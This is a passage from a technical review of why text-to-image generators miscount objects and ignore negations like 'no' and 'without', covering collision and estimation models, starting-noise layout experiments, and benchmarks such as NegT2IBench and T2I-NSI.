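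To check the detectors, three people counted the objects in each of 14,400 pictures. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was .82 for requests of up to 25 objects, .58 for 26 to 50 and .33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between detectors and people was above .80 for up to 50 objects and about .40 for 76 to 100. The decline in accuracy up to 50 objects is therefore well supported. Above 50, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the scores as a stress test, because people no longer agree reliably on how many objects a crowded picture contains.

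A closeness score also can't show whether the number in the prompt had any effect. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, calculated that a model drawing 16 objects for every request from 11 to 30 would have an average relative error of 0.27. Two simulated models that did follow the number, but loosely, had errors of 0.25 and 0.38.

### When objects merge

Wadhwa and colleagues propose a mechanism that could explain part of the decline. Suppose a picture has room for M distinguishable regions, each the size of an object as the generator draws it, and each of n objects lands in one at random. If two objects land in the same region, they merge, and a viewer sees only one.

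Any two objects share a region with probability 1/M, and n objects form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of colliding pairs, which is close to the number of missing objects as long as n is small compared with M:

expected shortfall ≈ n(n − 1) / (2M)

The formula slightly overstates the loss, because three objects in one region make three colliding pairs but only two objects disappear. With M = 100, it gives an average of 10 × 9 / 200 = 0.45 missing objects for a request of 10 (the exact value is 0.44) and 20 × 19 / 200 = 1.9 for a request of 20 (exact value 1.79). Doubling the request roughly quadruples the shortfall.

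The chance of a fully correct picture falls even faster. All n objects land in different regions with probability

(1 − 1/M) × (1 − 2/M) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/M)

which is 63% for ten objects and 13% for 20. The same arithmetic explains why two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday.

A grid gives every object its own region, so the shortfall is zero as long as n is no larger than M. If each object in a partly orderly layout takes a free region with probability λ and otherwise lands at random, the shortfall is about (1 − λ) × n(n − 1) / (2M). At λ = 0.5, the shortfall for 20 requested objects is about 0.95 instead of 1.9.

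Under this model, orderly layouts should score better, and in NumBench they did. Prompts that asked for a grid averaged .45, against .31 for scenes and .32 for random scatters. But the objects in a grid may also be larger or stand against a plainer background, which would make them easier to detect. The comparison also leaves out prompts that specified no layout, and in Guo and colleagues' test, asking for a grid did worse than asking for the number alone. Describing a grid in words is therefore unproven as a remedy, although some methods that supply the layout directly work much better.

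Collisions can only remove objects, so they can't explain why generators sometimes draw too many, as Kajić and colleagues found all 12 of their models tended to do. Collisions also can't explain why a generator tends to draw a particular number of objects. With M = 100, the predicted chance of a correct picture is 69% for nine objects and 63% for ten. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o drew nine objects correctly 65% of the time, close to the prediction, but ten only 12.5% of the time (5 of 40 pictures). Flux.1 Pro did much better with nine objects than with eight, which a collision model can't produce. Nine objects fill a three-by-three grid, so these generators may have learned a default arrangement for nine but not for eight or ten.

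If M is 100, the model is also inaccurate for very large numbers. It predicts that about 59 of 88 requested objects will remain visible, which would score .67 if the detectors saw them all, but CountGen averaged .129 for requests of that size. Either the generator has room for far fewer than 100 separate objects, or something other than merging causes most of the loss.

### Estimating instead of counting

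People can recognise up to about four objects at a glance without error, which psychologists call subitizing. If they have no time to count a larger group, they estimate. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, explain that these estimates follow Weber's law, which means their spread grows in proportion to the number of objects. A typical spread is 15%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 for ten objects and 3 for 20.

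If the estimates follow a bell curve, a person with this spread names the exact number about 26% of the time for 10 objects, 13% for 20 and 5% for 50. Exact accuracy falls even though the person's relative precision stays the same. A generator's accuracy could fall for the same reason, without any special difficulty at large numbers. People can avoid this decline by counting the objects one by one.

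Testolin and colleagues asked five generators for one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. Accuracy ranged from 28% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 44% for Flux. The researchers then compared each generator's pattern of answers with that of a simulated person who is always right up to four and estimates larger numbers with a spread of 15%, and found correlations between .77 and .91. An earlier version of the study, *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (2024), tested Weber's law more directly by plotting the logarithm of the spread against the logarithm of the average count, which should give a slope of 1 if the law holds. DALL·E 3's slopes were between 0.85 and 1.10 for all four kinds of object, while DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 fitted the law for some kinds but not others.

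Up to ten, generated counts behave much like human estimates, but the generators sometimes made mistakes even when asked for a single object. Their errors also depended on the kind of object, whereas people show a similar pattern for apples and butterflies. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) notes that the size and density of the objects do influence human estimates. In a few pictures, Flux and DALL·E 2 drew the wrong number of dots but arranged them in the shape of the requested digit, such as an 8.

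Testolin and colleagues also applied a test from child psychology. In this test, a child "knows" a number if they produce it at least 67% of the time when asked for it, and less than half the time when asked for another number. By this standard, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached three and no other generator got past two. Children who reach four usually go on to learn a counting procedure that works for any number, but none of the five generators showed signs of one.

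Above ten objects, some generators still draw roughly the number requested, while others do not. Yue and Vance had people count the objects in pictures from five open-weight models that were asked for 12 to 30 objects. Qwen-Image was exactly right 21% of the time, Flux.2 Klein 13%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 4%, SDXL 3% and Flux.1 Dev never. When Yue and Vance varied the number but kept the starting noise fixed, Qwen-Image and Flux.2 Klein generally drew more objects for larger requests, up to 25. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1 Dev stopped following the number soon after ten. The typical picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had between four and nine objects whatever the request, and Flux.1 Dev drew only one or two when asked for 30. Someone who wants a crowd of "about 20" can get something close from Qwen-Image, but probably not from Flux.1 Dev.

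There is less evidence on the newest systems. Yue and Vance tested no closed models, and NumBench doesn't identify the versions behind its commercial results, so neither study gives a score for GPT-Image 2.5, Nano Banana 2 or Qwen-Image 3. The highest recent scores come from systems that add another model to the generator. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports 90.3 out of 100 on the counting part of GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, for a system that combines Qwen-Image-2512 with a vision-language model. Automatic grading can inflate such results. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), the judge model Gemma 3n scored 2,280 counting pictures 4 to 6 points higher than people did.

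## Why the number word loses its hold on the picture

When a prompt asks for more than ten objects, the number loosely affects how many some generators draw and has almost no effect on others. Two studies have looked for the cause inside diffusion models. Zhao and colleagues trained three models on pictures with known counts and concluded that the starting noise largely determines how many objects appear. Yue and Vance changed the number while keeping the noise fixed, and concluded that the noise determines how a large group is laid out but not how many objects it contains. Both explanations depend on the order in which a picture forms.

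### What happens in the first steps

Yue and Vance ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 40 steps and recorded its estimate of the finished picture after each. They blurred each estimate until only its large light and dark areas remained, then compared it with the final picture, blurred in the same way. In a typical run, the correlation between the two reached 0.9 by step 2.

The number of objects settled later. By step 9, an object detector's count had come within one object or 10% of its final value, and stayed there, in 47% of runs that asked for four objects, 40% of those that asked for 12 and 28% of those that asked for 25. The true figures may be higher, because a detector can miss objects in a blurry early estimate.

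The number word has most of its effect in these early steps. Yue and Vance showed this by swapping "two" and "four" during five steps and using the original word for the rest. A swap during the first five steps changed the count for 58% of the object types, and 76% of those changes were towards the substituted number. Swaps from step 10 onwards changed far fewer counts and in no consistent direction.

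Swapping "twelve" and "twenty-five" in the first five steps also changed the count for 64% of the types. But only 46% of those changes were towards the substituted number, and writing the original number in digits changed the count for 59% of the types. The large number word affected the picture in these early steps, but its value made no clear difference.

A network drawing 25 chairs keeps no running tally. At each step it receives only the unfinished picture, the noise level and the prompt's vectors, so it would have to count the chairs afresh and compare the total with the prompt. *Make It Count* (2024) explains that this is hard because the model must keep track of each object separately, even if several look identical or overlap, and also carry out a computation over the whole picture. The model may still draw three chairs correctly if it has learned which layouts go with the word "three".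 Learning the layouts for "twenty-five" is harder because there are far more of them and fewer examples.

### Training on exact counts

If image generators miscount only because they lack well-labelled examples, training them on accurately labelled pictures should help. Photographs are poorly suited to testing this, because few show large numbers of objects and the labels are often wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore made pictures by pasting 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing at random positions on a grey background. They used between 1,000 and 500,000 of these pictures to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and Flux.1 Dev (12 billion). They then had the models draw 1 to 50 rabbits, an animal absent from the training pictures, and checked the results with an automatic counter that made almost no errors on rabbits in this style.

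Every combination of model and dataset had an exact accuracy below 23%. Training did bring the counts much closer to the request. Flux.1 Dev's average error fell from 13.8 objects to 4.3 after training on 1,000 pictures, but it was still 4.5 after training on 500,000. Accuracy was also low on the training data, so testing on an unfamiliar animal doesn't explain the failure.

Zhao and colleagues infer that the limit lies in the diffusion architecture itself, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They trained only a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, and each run used at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 640,000 pictures counting repeats. Larger datasets therefore added variety without increasing the maximum amount of training. A run with 1,000 pictures could use each one 640 times, while a run with 500,000 could use most of them only once.

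Diffusion models can learn exact numbers in an easier setting. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw one to ten spheres. With 2,000 training pictures, the models succeeded by memorising them. Accuracy collapsed with 10,000 or 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn a general rule from. It recovered with 100,000. Confining each sphere in the training pictures to its own grid cell raised accuracy at every dataset size.

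The architecture therefore doesn't rule out exact counts up to ten, but the usual training error is a poor guide to whether a model is learning to count. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on about 1,500 pictures that were more realistic, its training error fell while its counting got worse.

### Writing the layout into the noise

Zhao and colleagues next examined the starting noise by combining each of 100 noise arrays with 3,000 prompts, using the version of Flux.1 Dev that they had fine-tuned on 5,000 pictures. A given array tended to produce objects in the same places regardless of the prompt. With prompts for 30 to 50 objects, about half of the pictures from a given array also had counts clustered around particular values, which differed from one array to the next.

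This dependence on the noise suggested a remedy. For a request of 20 rabbits, a program chooses 20 boxes and marks them in the starting noise, either by multiplying the noise inside each box by 0.1 or by filling every box with the same sample of noise. Zhao and colleagues trained Flux.1 Dev with noise marked in this way, so that it could learn to draw one object in each box. They also tried a version that left the noise alone and described every object separately in the prompt. These are the percentages of pictures with exactly the requested number:

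| Objects requested | Ordinary noise | Noise scaled down in each box | Same noise in each box | Objects listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 77.8 | 87.8 | 95.6 | 83.3 |
| 10–20 | 19.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 30.0 |
| 20–30 | 3.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 8.0 |
| Over 30 | 3.8 | 75.0 | 63.8 | 7.6 |
| All | 20.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 25.8 |

Scaling down the noise raised overall accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%, while listing the objects raised it only to 25.8%. In the noise-scaling method, the program does the counting and the network only fills the boxes. The result shows that Flux.1 Dev can draw large numbers of objects when given a layout, but not that it can work out a layout from the number.

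The gain was smaller on realistic scenes with two to six objects, because ordinary training had left less room for improvement at such small numbers. On these scenes, a related method that adds a soft bump to the noise at each position raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

### Telling loose following from no following

Yue and Vance wanted to know whether a number above ten has any effect in models as released. Accuracy alone can't show this. Suppose one model draws 9 objects when asked for 12 and 17 when asked for 25, while another draws 14 and 11. Both are wrong both times, but only the first draws more objects for the larger request.

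Their measure, which they call order, captures this difference. They generate pictures of the same object from the same starting noise with two different numbers, c and a larger number c′. They discard pairs with equal counts and calculate how often the larger request produced more objects:

order = P(n(c′) > n(c), given that n(c′) ≠ n(c))

Here n(c) is the number of objects the model draws when asked for c. An order of 1 means a larger request always gives more objects. At 0.5, the number drawn doesn't consistently rise or fall as the request grows, and below 0.5, larger requests tend to give fewer objects.

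For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated two versions of a model that follows the number loosely, multiplying each request by a random factor. Asked for 20 objects, the tighter version draws between 15 and 27 about two-thirds of the time, and the looser version between 13 and 31. For requests of 12 to 30, both versions are exactly right only 5% to 7% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is right 4% of the time, so an exact-match score barely separates it from a model that follows the number loosely. Their order scores for requests of 12 to 25 differ clearly, at 0.72 to 0.80 for the simulation and 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

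People counted 3,088 pictures for the study without seeing the prompts. Two people counted each picture separately, and a third did so if they disagreed. These are the orders for the five models, based on 16 types of object:

| Model (2026) | Order, 2–8 objects | Order, 12–25 objects | 95% interval for 12–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | .99 | .78 | .65–.90 |
| Flux.2 Klein | .89 | .73 | .62–.84 |
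| SDXL | .89 | .65 | .53–.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | .80 | .57 | .43–.69 |
| Flux.1 Dev | .90 | .47 | .30–.64 |

All five models follow small numbers. Yue and Vance define a model's reach as the range over which it follows the number. Above ten, they require an order at least as high as that of the looser simulation. By this standard, only Qwen-Image and Flux.2 Klein have a reach extending to 25.

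SDXL falls short in the table, but its order rose to 0.78 on a different set of objects, which the researchers had screened to be easy for a detector to pick out. The range of numbers a model responds to therefore depends partly on what it has to draw. That range can also end abruptly. Flux.2 Klein typically drew 20 objects for a request of 25 but only nine for a request of 30.

### Does the noise fix the count?

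Yue and Vance's pictures partly confirm what Zhao and colleagues found. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing the requested number of objects between 12, 20 and 30 left the layout mostly unchanged. Small greyscale thumbnails of pictures that differed only in the requested number had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.10 when only the seed differed.

However, requesting a different number changed the count by an average factor of about 1.7, in no consistent direction. Changing the seed or writing the same number in digits changed it by a factor of 1.6, and even replacing "photo" with "photograph" changed it by a factor of 1.5. For requests of two, four and eight objects, a different number changed the count by a factor of 1.9, usually in the right direction, and the other changes had much smaller effects.

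To find out which part of the noise matters, Yue and Vance replaced only its fine detail and kept all structure coarser than about an eighth of the picture's width. The layout was preserved as well as when the number in the prompt changed. But the count of a large group shifted about two-thirds as far as it did with a new number in the prompt, on a logarithmic scale. Counts made by people gave a similar ratio, 0.69, though with a wide interval of 0.38 to 1.20. The coarse part of the noise thus appears to fix the composition, while the number of objects also depends on much finer detail.

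The two studies disagree partly because they used different models. Zhao and colleagues tested a model they had fine-tuned on drawings of objects against a plain background, so the composition consists only of where the objects are. They note that training increases the dependence on the noise. Yue and Vance used unmodified models, including Flux.1 Dev, which Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned. In the unmodified Flux.1 Dev, switching the prompt between 12 and 25 objects changed the number of objects people counted 1.64 times as much as a new seed did, though not reliably in the right direction. The noise alone therefore did not determine the count.

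The two designs also support different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues fixed the entire noise array, so they could not separate the effects of its coarse and fine parts. Their experiment with boxes does show that a layout in the noise is enough to produce a large count. Yue and Vance changed one thing at a time, so they can attribute a change in the count to the number, the wording or part of the noise. But their clearest results come from one model, and they can't show why its training left words for large numbers without a direction. The evidence supports the claim that noise fixes the layout in both kinds of model, but it supports the stronger claim that noise fixes the count only in the fine-tuned kind.

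### Telling the model a number and showing it one

Information about the size of a number reaches the part of the model that draws the picture. Yue and Vance tested whether the text encoder loses this information by turning "twelve" and "twenty-five" into nearly the same vectors. They fitted a simple linear model to the CLIP vectors that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives, and it correctly ordered 89% of pairs of large numbers it had not encountered before, compared with 98% for small numbers.

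Lack of space doesn't explain the failure either. Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, but asking for a larger number still did not reliably produce more objects. Objects merging, as in the collision model, may lower the count in a crowded picture, but it can't be the main reason this model stops following the number.

Strengthening the number word did not help either. When Yue and Vance amplified the difference between the predictions for "twelve" and "twenty-five" during the first ten steps, the order stayed close to 0.5. They also added the difference between the predictions for "four" and "two" to a request for twelve objects. At the strongest setting, the typical count fell from eight to four, though it should have risen if that difference represented "more". The model appears to have learned what "four" looks like without learning a general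 direction from fewer objects to more.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws the right number of objects much more often when it starts from a rough picture containing that number. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own images, arranged the requested number of copies in a grid and mixed the grid with a large amount of noise. The model then ran the last 31 of its 40 steps on the noisy grid with the ordinary prompt. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, people counted exactly the right number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt.

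The benefit doesn't come only from copying the object. A grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave the right number in 24% of pictures, according to a detector. Describing the same grid in words, such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", gave the right number in 7%.

A grid can override the number in the prompt. When the number in the prompt differed from the number in the grid, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SDXL and Flux.1 Dev drew the prompt's number in less than 4% of pictures and kept the grid's number in at least half. Changing the name of the object had a much larger effect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as the newly named object in 75% of pictures. The comparison between grid and number word favours the grid, though, because the grid is introduced after most of the steps in which number words have their effect. Pictures that started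 from a grid also scored lower on an automatic measure of human preference.

### Correcting the count during generation

Other researchers have looked for information about the count inside the generator. In *CountSteer*, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for one to four objects. They sorted 400 pictures by hand into correct and incorrect counts, then compared the query vectors, through which picture regions attend to the words, during the first ten of 50 steps. The vectors for the two groups had visibly different distributions, which Boo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model already encodes whether its count is right.

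They then subtracted the average vector of the incorrect pictures from that of the correct ones, and added a scaled version of the difference while generating new pictures. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54% on 100 test pictures, a gain that could easily be chance. Query vectors also depend on the unfinished picture, so the difference between them may reflect clutter or overlap, which make errors more likely, rather than the number itself.

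CountGen, the method that Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2025) present in the published version of *Make It Count*, uses internal information more directly. Some of SDXL's internal vectors differ between objects of the same kind, so CountGen can separate the objects and count them partway through generation. If one is missing, a second network predicts its shape and position from the layout of the others. CountGen then generates the picture again and guides it towards the corrected layout. In tests on two sets of prompts, Binyamin and colleagues found its counts much more accurate than those of existing methods.

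CountGen adds an explicit count, which a plain diffusion model lacks, and a way to act on it before the picture is finished. It builds the corrected layout from the model's own, so the result suits the prompt and the seed better than a standard grid would. But it has to separate the objects correctly first, and its NumBench scores fell steeply as the requested number grew.

*Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a program that changes the prompt's vectors. The program draws a picture, estimates how many objects it contains, adjusts the vectors to reduce the error and draws again. This improves counts without retraining the generator, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimate and takes several attempts for each picture.

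### Training the number word

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) describes an early attempt to fix the problem by fine-tuning the text encoder, CLIP, to be more sensitive to numbers. An Imagen model trained with the fine-tuned encoder was 1.5 to 2 times as likely to draw the requested number of objects as one trained with ordinary CLIP. The prompts asked for at most ten objects, and most of the training examples showed two to six. A better encoder can help with small numbers, but Yue and Vance's results suggest that it would do little for large ones in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the number already reaches the rest of the model.

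Reward training works on the generator instead. The model draws several pictures for a prompt, a detector checks the counts, and training makes pictures like the correct ones more likely. This improves the counts that the rewards cover and some just above them. Flow-GRPO rewarded counts of two to four, and when Yue and Vance tested it on requests of up to 30 objects, they found almost no improvement above ten. Another version, rewarded for counts of two to seven, drew the right number in 11.2% of pictures for requests of 10 to 30 objects, up from 5.7% before training. Most of those correct pictures showed 10 or 11 objects, and for requests of 12 or more, only 3.5% were correct.

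Yue and Vance also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pictures with large numbers of objects. They used 1,653 of the model's own pictures with 12 to 30 objects, along with 384 ordinary ones with two to four. The model had generated the larger sets from grids and other arrangements of copied objects. A detector had confirmed that each count matched its prompt. When people counted the objects in the trained model's pictures, exact accuracy for requests of 12 to 30 had risen from 4% to 11%. Most of the gain came at 12, the most common large number in the training pictures. After training, the model typically drew 12 objects whether the prompt asked for 12, 16, 20 or 25.

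A second model was trained on the same pictures, but with the number words shuffled among the large groups. It typically drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can therefore draw large groups from text alone, but neither version learned to draw more objects when the requested number was higher.

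## Negated requests: what counts as following "no", "not" and "without"

All 12 models that Kajić and colleagues tested on quantity words did worst with "no", even though asking for zero objects should avoid most of the problems with large counts. Absent objects don't merge with their neighbours, and a generator doesn't have to keep track of them. Negation also goes beyond counting, because a prompt can rule out a colour, a material or a position as well as an object.

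### What a negated prompt demands

An image follows a negated prompt such as "a desk without a lamp" if it shows a desk and no lamp. Showing all or part of the excluded content is called under-suppression. A negated prompt differs from a negative prompt, which is a separate input field listing content to steer away from.

The target of a negation, meaning the thing it rules out, can be an object, an attribute or a relation. "A non-wooden bench" still requires a bench, made of any material except wood. "A backpack that is not above the parking meter" still requires both objects, but the backpack may be below the meter or beside it. Sometimes the wording leaves the target unclear. A room with "no red chairs" could contain blue chairs or no chairs at all.

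English also has several ways to express a negation. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, distinguish negation by syntax, by affix and by a word of opposite meaning. Each form can apply to each kind of target:

| Target | Syntax | Affix | Opposite word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | a desk without a lamp | a treeless street | a tiger absent from a clearing |
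| Attribute | a plate that is not clean | an unlit lamp | a dirty plate |
| Relation | a cup that is not on the table | a boat untethered from the dock | a backpack far from the parking meter |

Some of these forms are harder to follow than others. "Dirty" describes what to draw, so a model can follow it without handling negation. "Not clean" names the property that should be missing. "Without a lamp" also names the object to leave out, and it doesn't specify what should fill the space.

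### Passing by luck and passing by omission

A picture can satisfy a negated prompt even if the generator ignored the negation. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a cup that is not flying". Cups rarely fly, so almost any picture of a cup will pass.

Luck can greatly affect pass rates. Suppose a generator ignores every instruction about colour and paints cups in ten colours, including red, equally often. It will draw "a red cup" correctly 10% of the time and "a non-red cup" correctly 90% of the time. The 90% is not evidence that it understands "non-", so a pass rate means little unless we know how often the target would have appeared anyway.

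A test can also wrongly pass a picture that leaves out the object. If the prompt asks for a non-wooden bench, a test that checks only for wooden benches will pass a picture with no bench. This favours weak generators, which leave out more of what a prompt mentions.

A negation can also be especially hard to follow when the scene usually contains the excluded object. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) observed in *Negation without Confusion* that generators reliably leave bread out of a room but often draw it when asked for "a bakery without bread". The models have learned to associate bakeries with bread, so the words "bakery" and "bread" both make bread more likely to appear.

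Park and colleagues also scored 480 negated prompts, grouped by negating word, using an automatic question-answering measure from 0 to 1. Flux.1 averaged 0.76 on prompts with "no" and 0.25 on prompts with "without", but the words came with different scenes, which may explain the gap. Stable Diffusion 3 got the same two averages, which suggests that the groups were small.

### Forbidden colours, materials and positions

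Elfatairy and colleagues designed their benchmark, NegT2IBench, to limit both traps. Its 4,800 prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of relation: direction, proximity, relative size and depth. Each prompt makes zero to two positive statements, such as "a red cup", and zero to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". The number of objects depends only on the number of statements, so the researchers could compare positive and negated prompts of equal complexity.

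A language model chose attributes and relations that could plausibly apply to the objects, so that a picture would be less likely to satisfy a negation by luck. A picture also fails unless every named object appears, so it can't pass by leaving one out. The first safeguard is imperfect, because the prompts include requests for "a non-brown orange" and "a non-plastic sandwich", which ordinary pictures of an orange and a sandwich would satisfy.

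In October 2026, the researchers reported results for eleven configurations of open-weight models, based on 211,200 pictures, four per prompt. An object detector located the objects, and other programs used fixed rules to check colours, materials and distances. On 600 pictures that people also labelled, the automatic verdicts agreed with the majority of annotators at 0.72 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for individual negated statements (0.56), but the annotators also agreed less with one another on these (0.60).

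Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by 23 percentage points on average. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest model. These are the percentages of fully correct pictures for seven configurations:

| Model (October 2026) | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum of the two | Two positive and two negated |
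|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 118.9 | 6.4 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 115.9 | 6.2 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 110.9 | 8.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 110.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 102.7 | 5.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 72.8 | 29.0 | 101.8 | 4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 80.2 | 0.5 |

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. Janus-Pro-7B's score barely fell, partly because it started lower. The sum of a model's scores on the plain and negated prompts is more informative. Under the benchmark's rules, a picture that passes "a red cup" always fails "a non-red cup". A model that ignored "non-" and "not" would draw the same kinds of picture for both prompts, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%, provided the two sets of prompts were otherwise alike. FLUX.2 Dev's sum of 118.9% implies that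 the negation changed at least some of its pictures. FLUX.2 Klein's 101.8% is within the margin of error of 100%, so there is no clear sign that negation affected it. A sum below 100% is ambiguous, because missing objects lower both scores.

The same reasoning helps to interpret the six categories. On colour, the average across all eleven configurations fell from 85.0% for one positive statement to 31.3% for one negated statement. These sum to 116.3%, so "non-" had some effect. But a generator that chose colours at random would have avoided the forbidden one about 90% of the time, so naming a colour to exclude it seems to make it more likely to appear. The low score may also be partly because the forbidden colour was sometimes the object's usual one, and because the scoring rule counts a colour as present if it is nearly tied with the best match.

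On proximity, the average score was only slightly lower for negated statements, at 43.2% against 45.8%. This does not necessarily mean that the generators followed "not". The benchmark classifies every pair of objects as either near or far, so a generator that ignored "not" and placed objects near each other half the time would score equally on "far from" and "not far from". Depth was the only category in which negated statements scored higher, at 44.0% against 41.7%. Over all the prompts, however, more than half of the negated depth statements that passed did so only because the program could not tell which object was in front.

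Elfatairy and colleagues also recorded why each statement failed. Of 280,067 failed statements, 41.5% were negated statements for which the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. Another 25.9% were positive statements for which the picture showed the wrong attribute or relation, and most of the rest involved missing or extra objects. Half of all the statements were negated, so the forbidden attribute or relation appeared for about 49% of the negated ones.

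Accuracy fell sharply when a prompt combined several statements. With two positive and two negated statements, HunyuanImage 2.1 scored highest, at 8.4%. Much of this decline would occur even if each statement succeeded independently at the model's single-statement rate, which would give an expected score of 0.662² × 0.447², or 8.8%. FLUX.2 Dev scored 6.4%, below the 10.6% predicted by the same calculation, so combining statements can cause additional errors.

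In one comparison, the researchers replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to distinguish captions with and without negation. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the range of chance variation. However, the original model ran with a guidance weight of 9.0 and the modified one with 7.5. The lower weight could have hidden a benefit of the new encoder or produced the small gain by itself. The result doesn't show that simply swapping the encoder helps, but it doesn't rule out that a better encoder would.

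NegT2IBench doesn't cover the most familiar kind of negation, in which a whole object should be absent, and it uses only "non-" and "not". Gautam and colleagues tested requests to leave out objects and used a wider range of wordings.

### The same scene with and without the target

T2I-NSI, a benchmark that Gautam and colleagues presented in November 2026, pairs every negated prompt with a positive one. For example, it pairs "There is not an ambulance on the road" with "An ambulance is on the road", and both prompts describe the same rural highway. The benchmark contains 759,869 pairs, built from a list of 5,082 objects. The researchers generated pictures for about 152,000 of these pairs with three open-weight models, using the same seed for both prompts in a pair.

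The score for a pair is the difference between two measurements:

score = R⁺ − R⁻

R⁺ and R⁻ are the target's estimated presence in the pictures from the positive and negated prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the target is clearly visible when the prompt asks for it and absent when the prompt excludes it. A score of 0 means that it is equally visible in both pictures, and a negative score means that it is more visible when excluded. Because the score compares the two pictures, a generator gets no credit for leaving out an object it never draws. A separate measure checks whether the rest of the scene is preserved.

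Three vision-language programs each estimate whether the target is present, and the median of their answers is the result. They always check for the positive description, such as "lit lamp" for a prompt about an unlit lamp, because such programs answer negative questions less reliably.

The open-weight models scored close to zero, with 0.038 for FLUX.2 Klein, 0.031 for Qwen-Image-2512 and 0.020 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Some closed models did better. To compare them fairly, the researchers also ran the closed models' prompts through all three open models. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on 1,200 pairs, against an average of 0.027 for the open models on the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, had a similar lead on 717 pairs. Midjourney v7 was indistinguishable from the open models, though it received only 228 pairs, all with negation by syntax.

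Scores such as GPT-Image-1.5's 0.093 are useful for comparing models and prompts, but their absolute size understates success, and 0.093 does not mean that the model followed 9.3% of the negations. One of the three programs, CLIP, gives nearly every picture a value of about 0.6, and the object detector's average output hardly changes between the positive and negated pictures. Suppose the three programs give 0.61, 0.95 and 0.70 for the positive picture and 0.60, 0.05 and 0.70 for the negated one. The second program's output has reversed completely, but the median falls only from 0.70 to 0.60.

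Among the open models, negation by an opposite word had the most effect and negation by syntax the least. FLUX.2 Klein scored 0.058 with opposite words, 0.029 with affixes and 0.027 with syntax. Qwen-Image-2512 scored only 0.011 with syntax. This order is plausible, since a word like "dirty" describes what to draw.

Relations had the lowest T2I-NSI scores for all three open models. A low score means that "not" had little effect on the picture. In NegT2IBench, the largest drop was for colour and the drop for relations was smaller, but a small drop can also mean that "not" had little effect, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The scoring programs may also be worse at recognising relations than objects, which would lower the scores whatever the generator drew.

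### What people found in the pictures

Gautam and colleagues asked nine annotators to check a sample of the pictures without seeing the prompts. The main sample contained 600 pairs, half from FLUX.2 Klein and half from Qwen-Image-2512. The target was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts. A target counted as visible if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off the researchers chose after inspecting the ratings. The automatic measure gave 85.3% at the same cut-off.

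This is much higher than the 49% of NegT2IBench's negated statements for which the forbidden attribute or relation appeared, but the two figures come from different tasks. Many of NegT2IBench's forbidden relations would be absent from a good share of pictures by chance, whereas a T2I-NSI prompt typically describes a full scene and then excludes a prominent part of it. NegT2IBench also counts missing objects as a separate kind of failure.

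The automatic labels for individual pairs are much less reliable than the overall visibility figure. A pair counted as a success if R⁺ was at least 0.7 and R⁻ at most 0.3. By this rule, 0.5% of the sampled pairs were successes, compared with 6.2% by the annotators' ratings. Across all the labels, people and the automatic measure agreed on 42% of pairs, which is barely better than chance (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreement was about pairs that the programs left unclassified. In 283 of those 502 pairs, people judged that the target was clearly present in both pictures.

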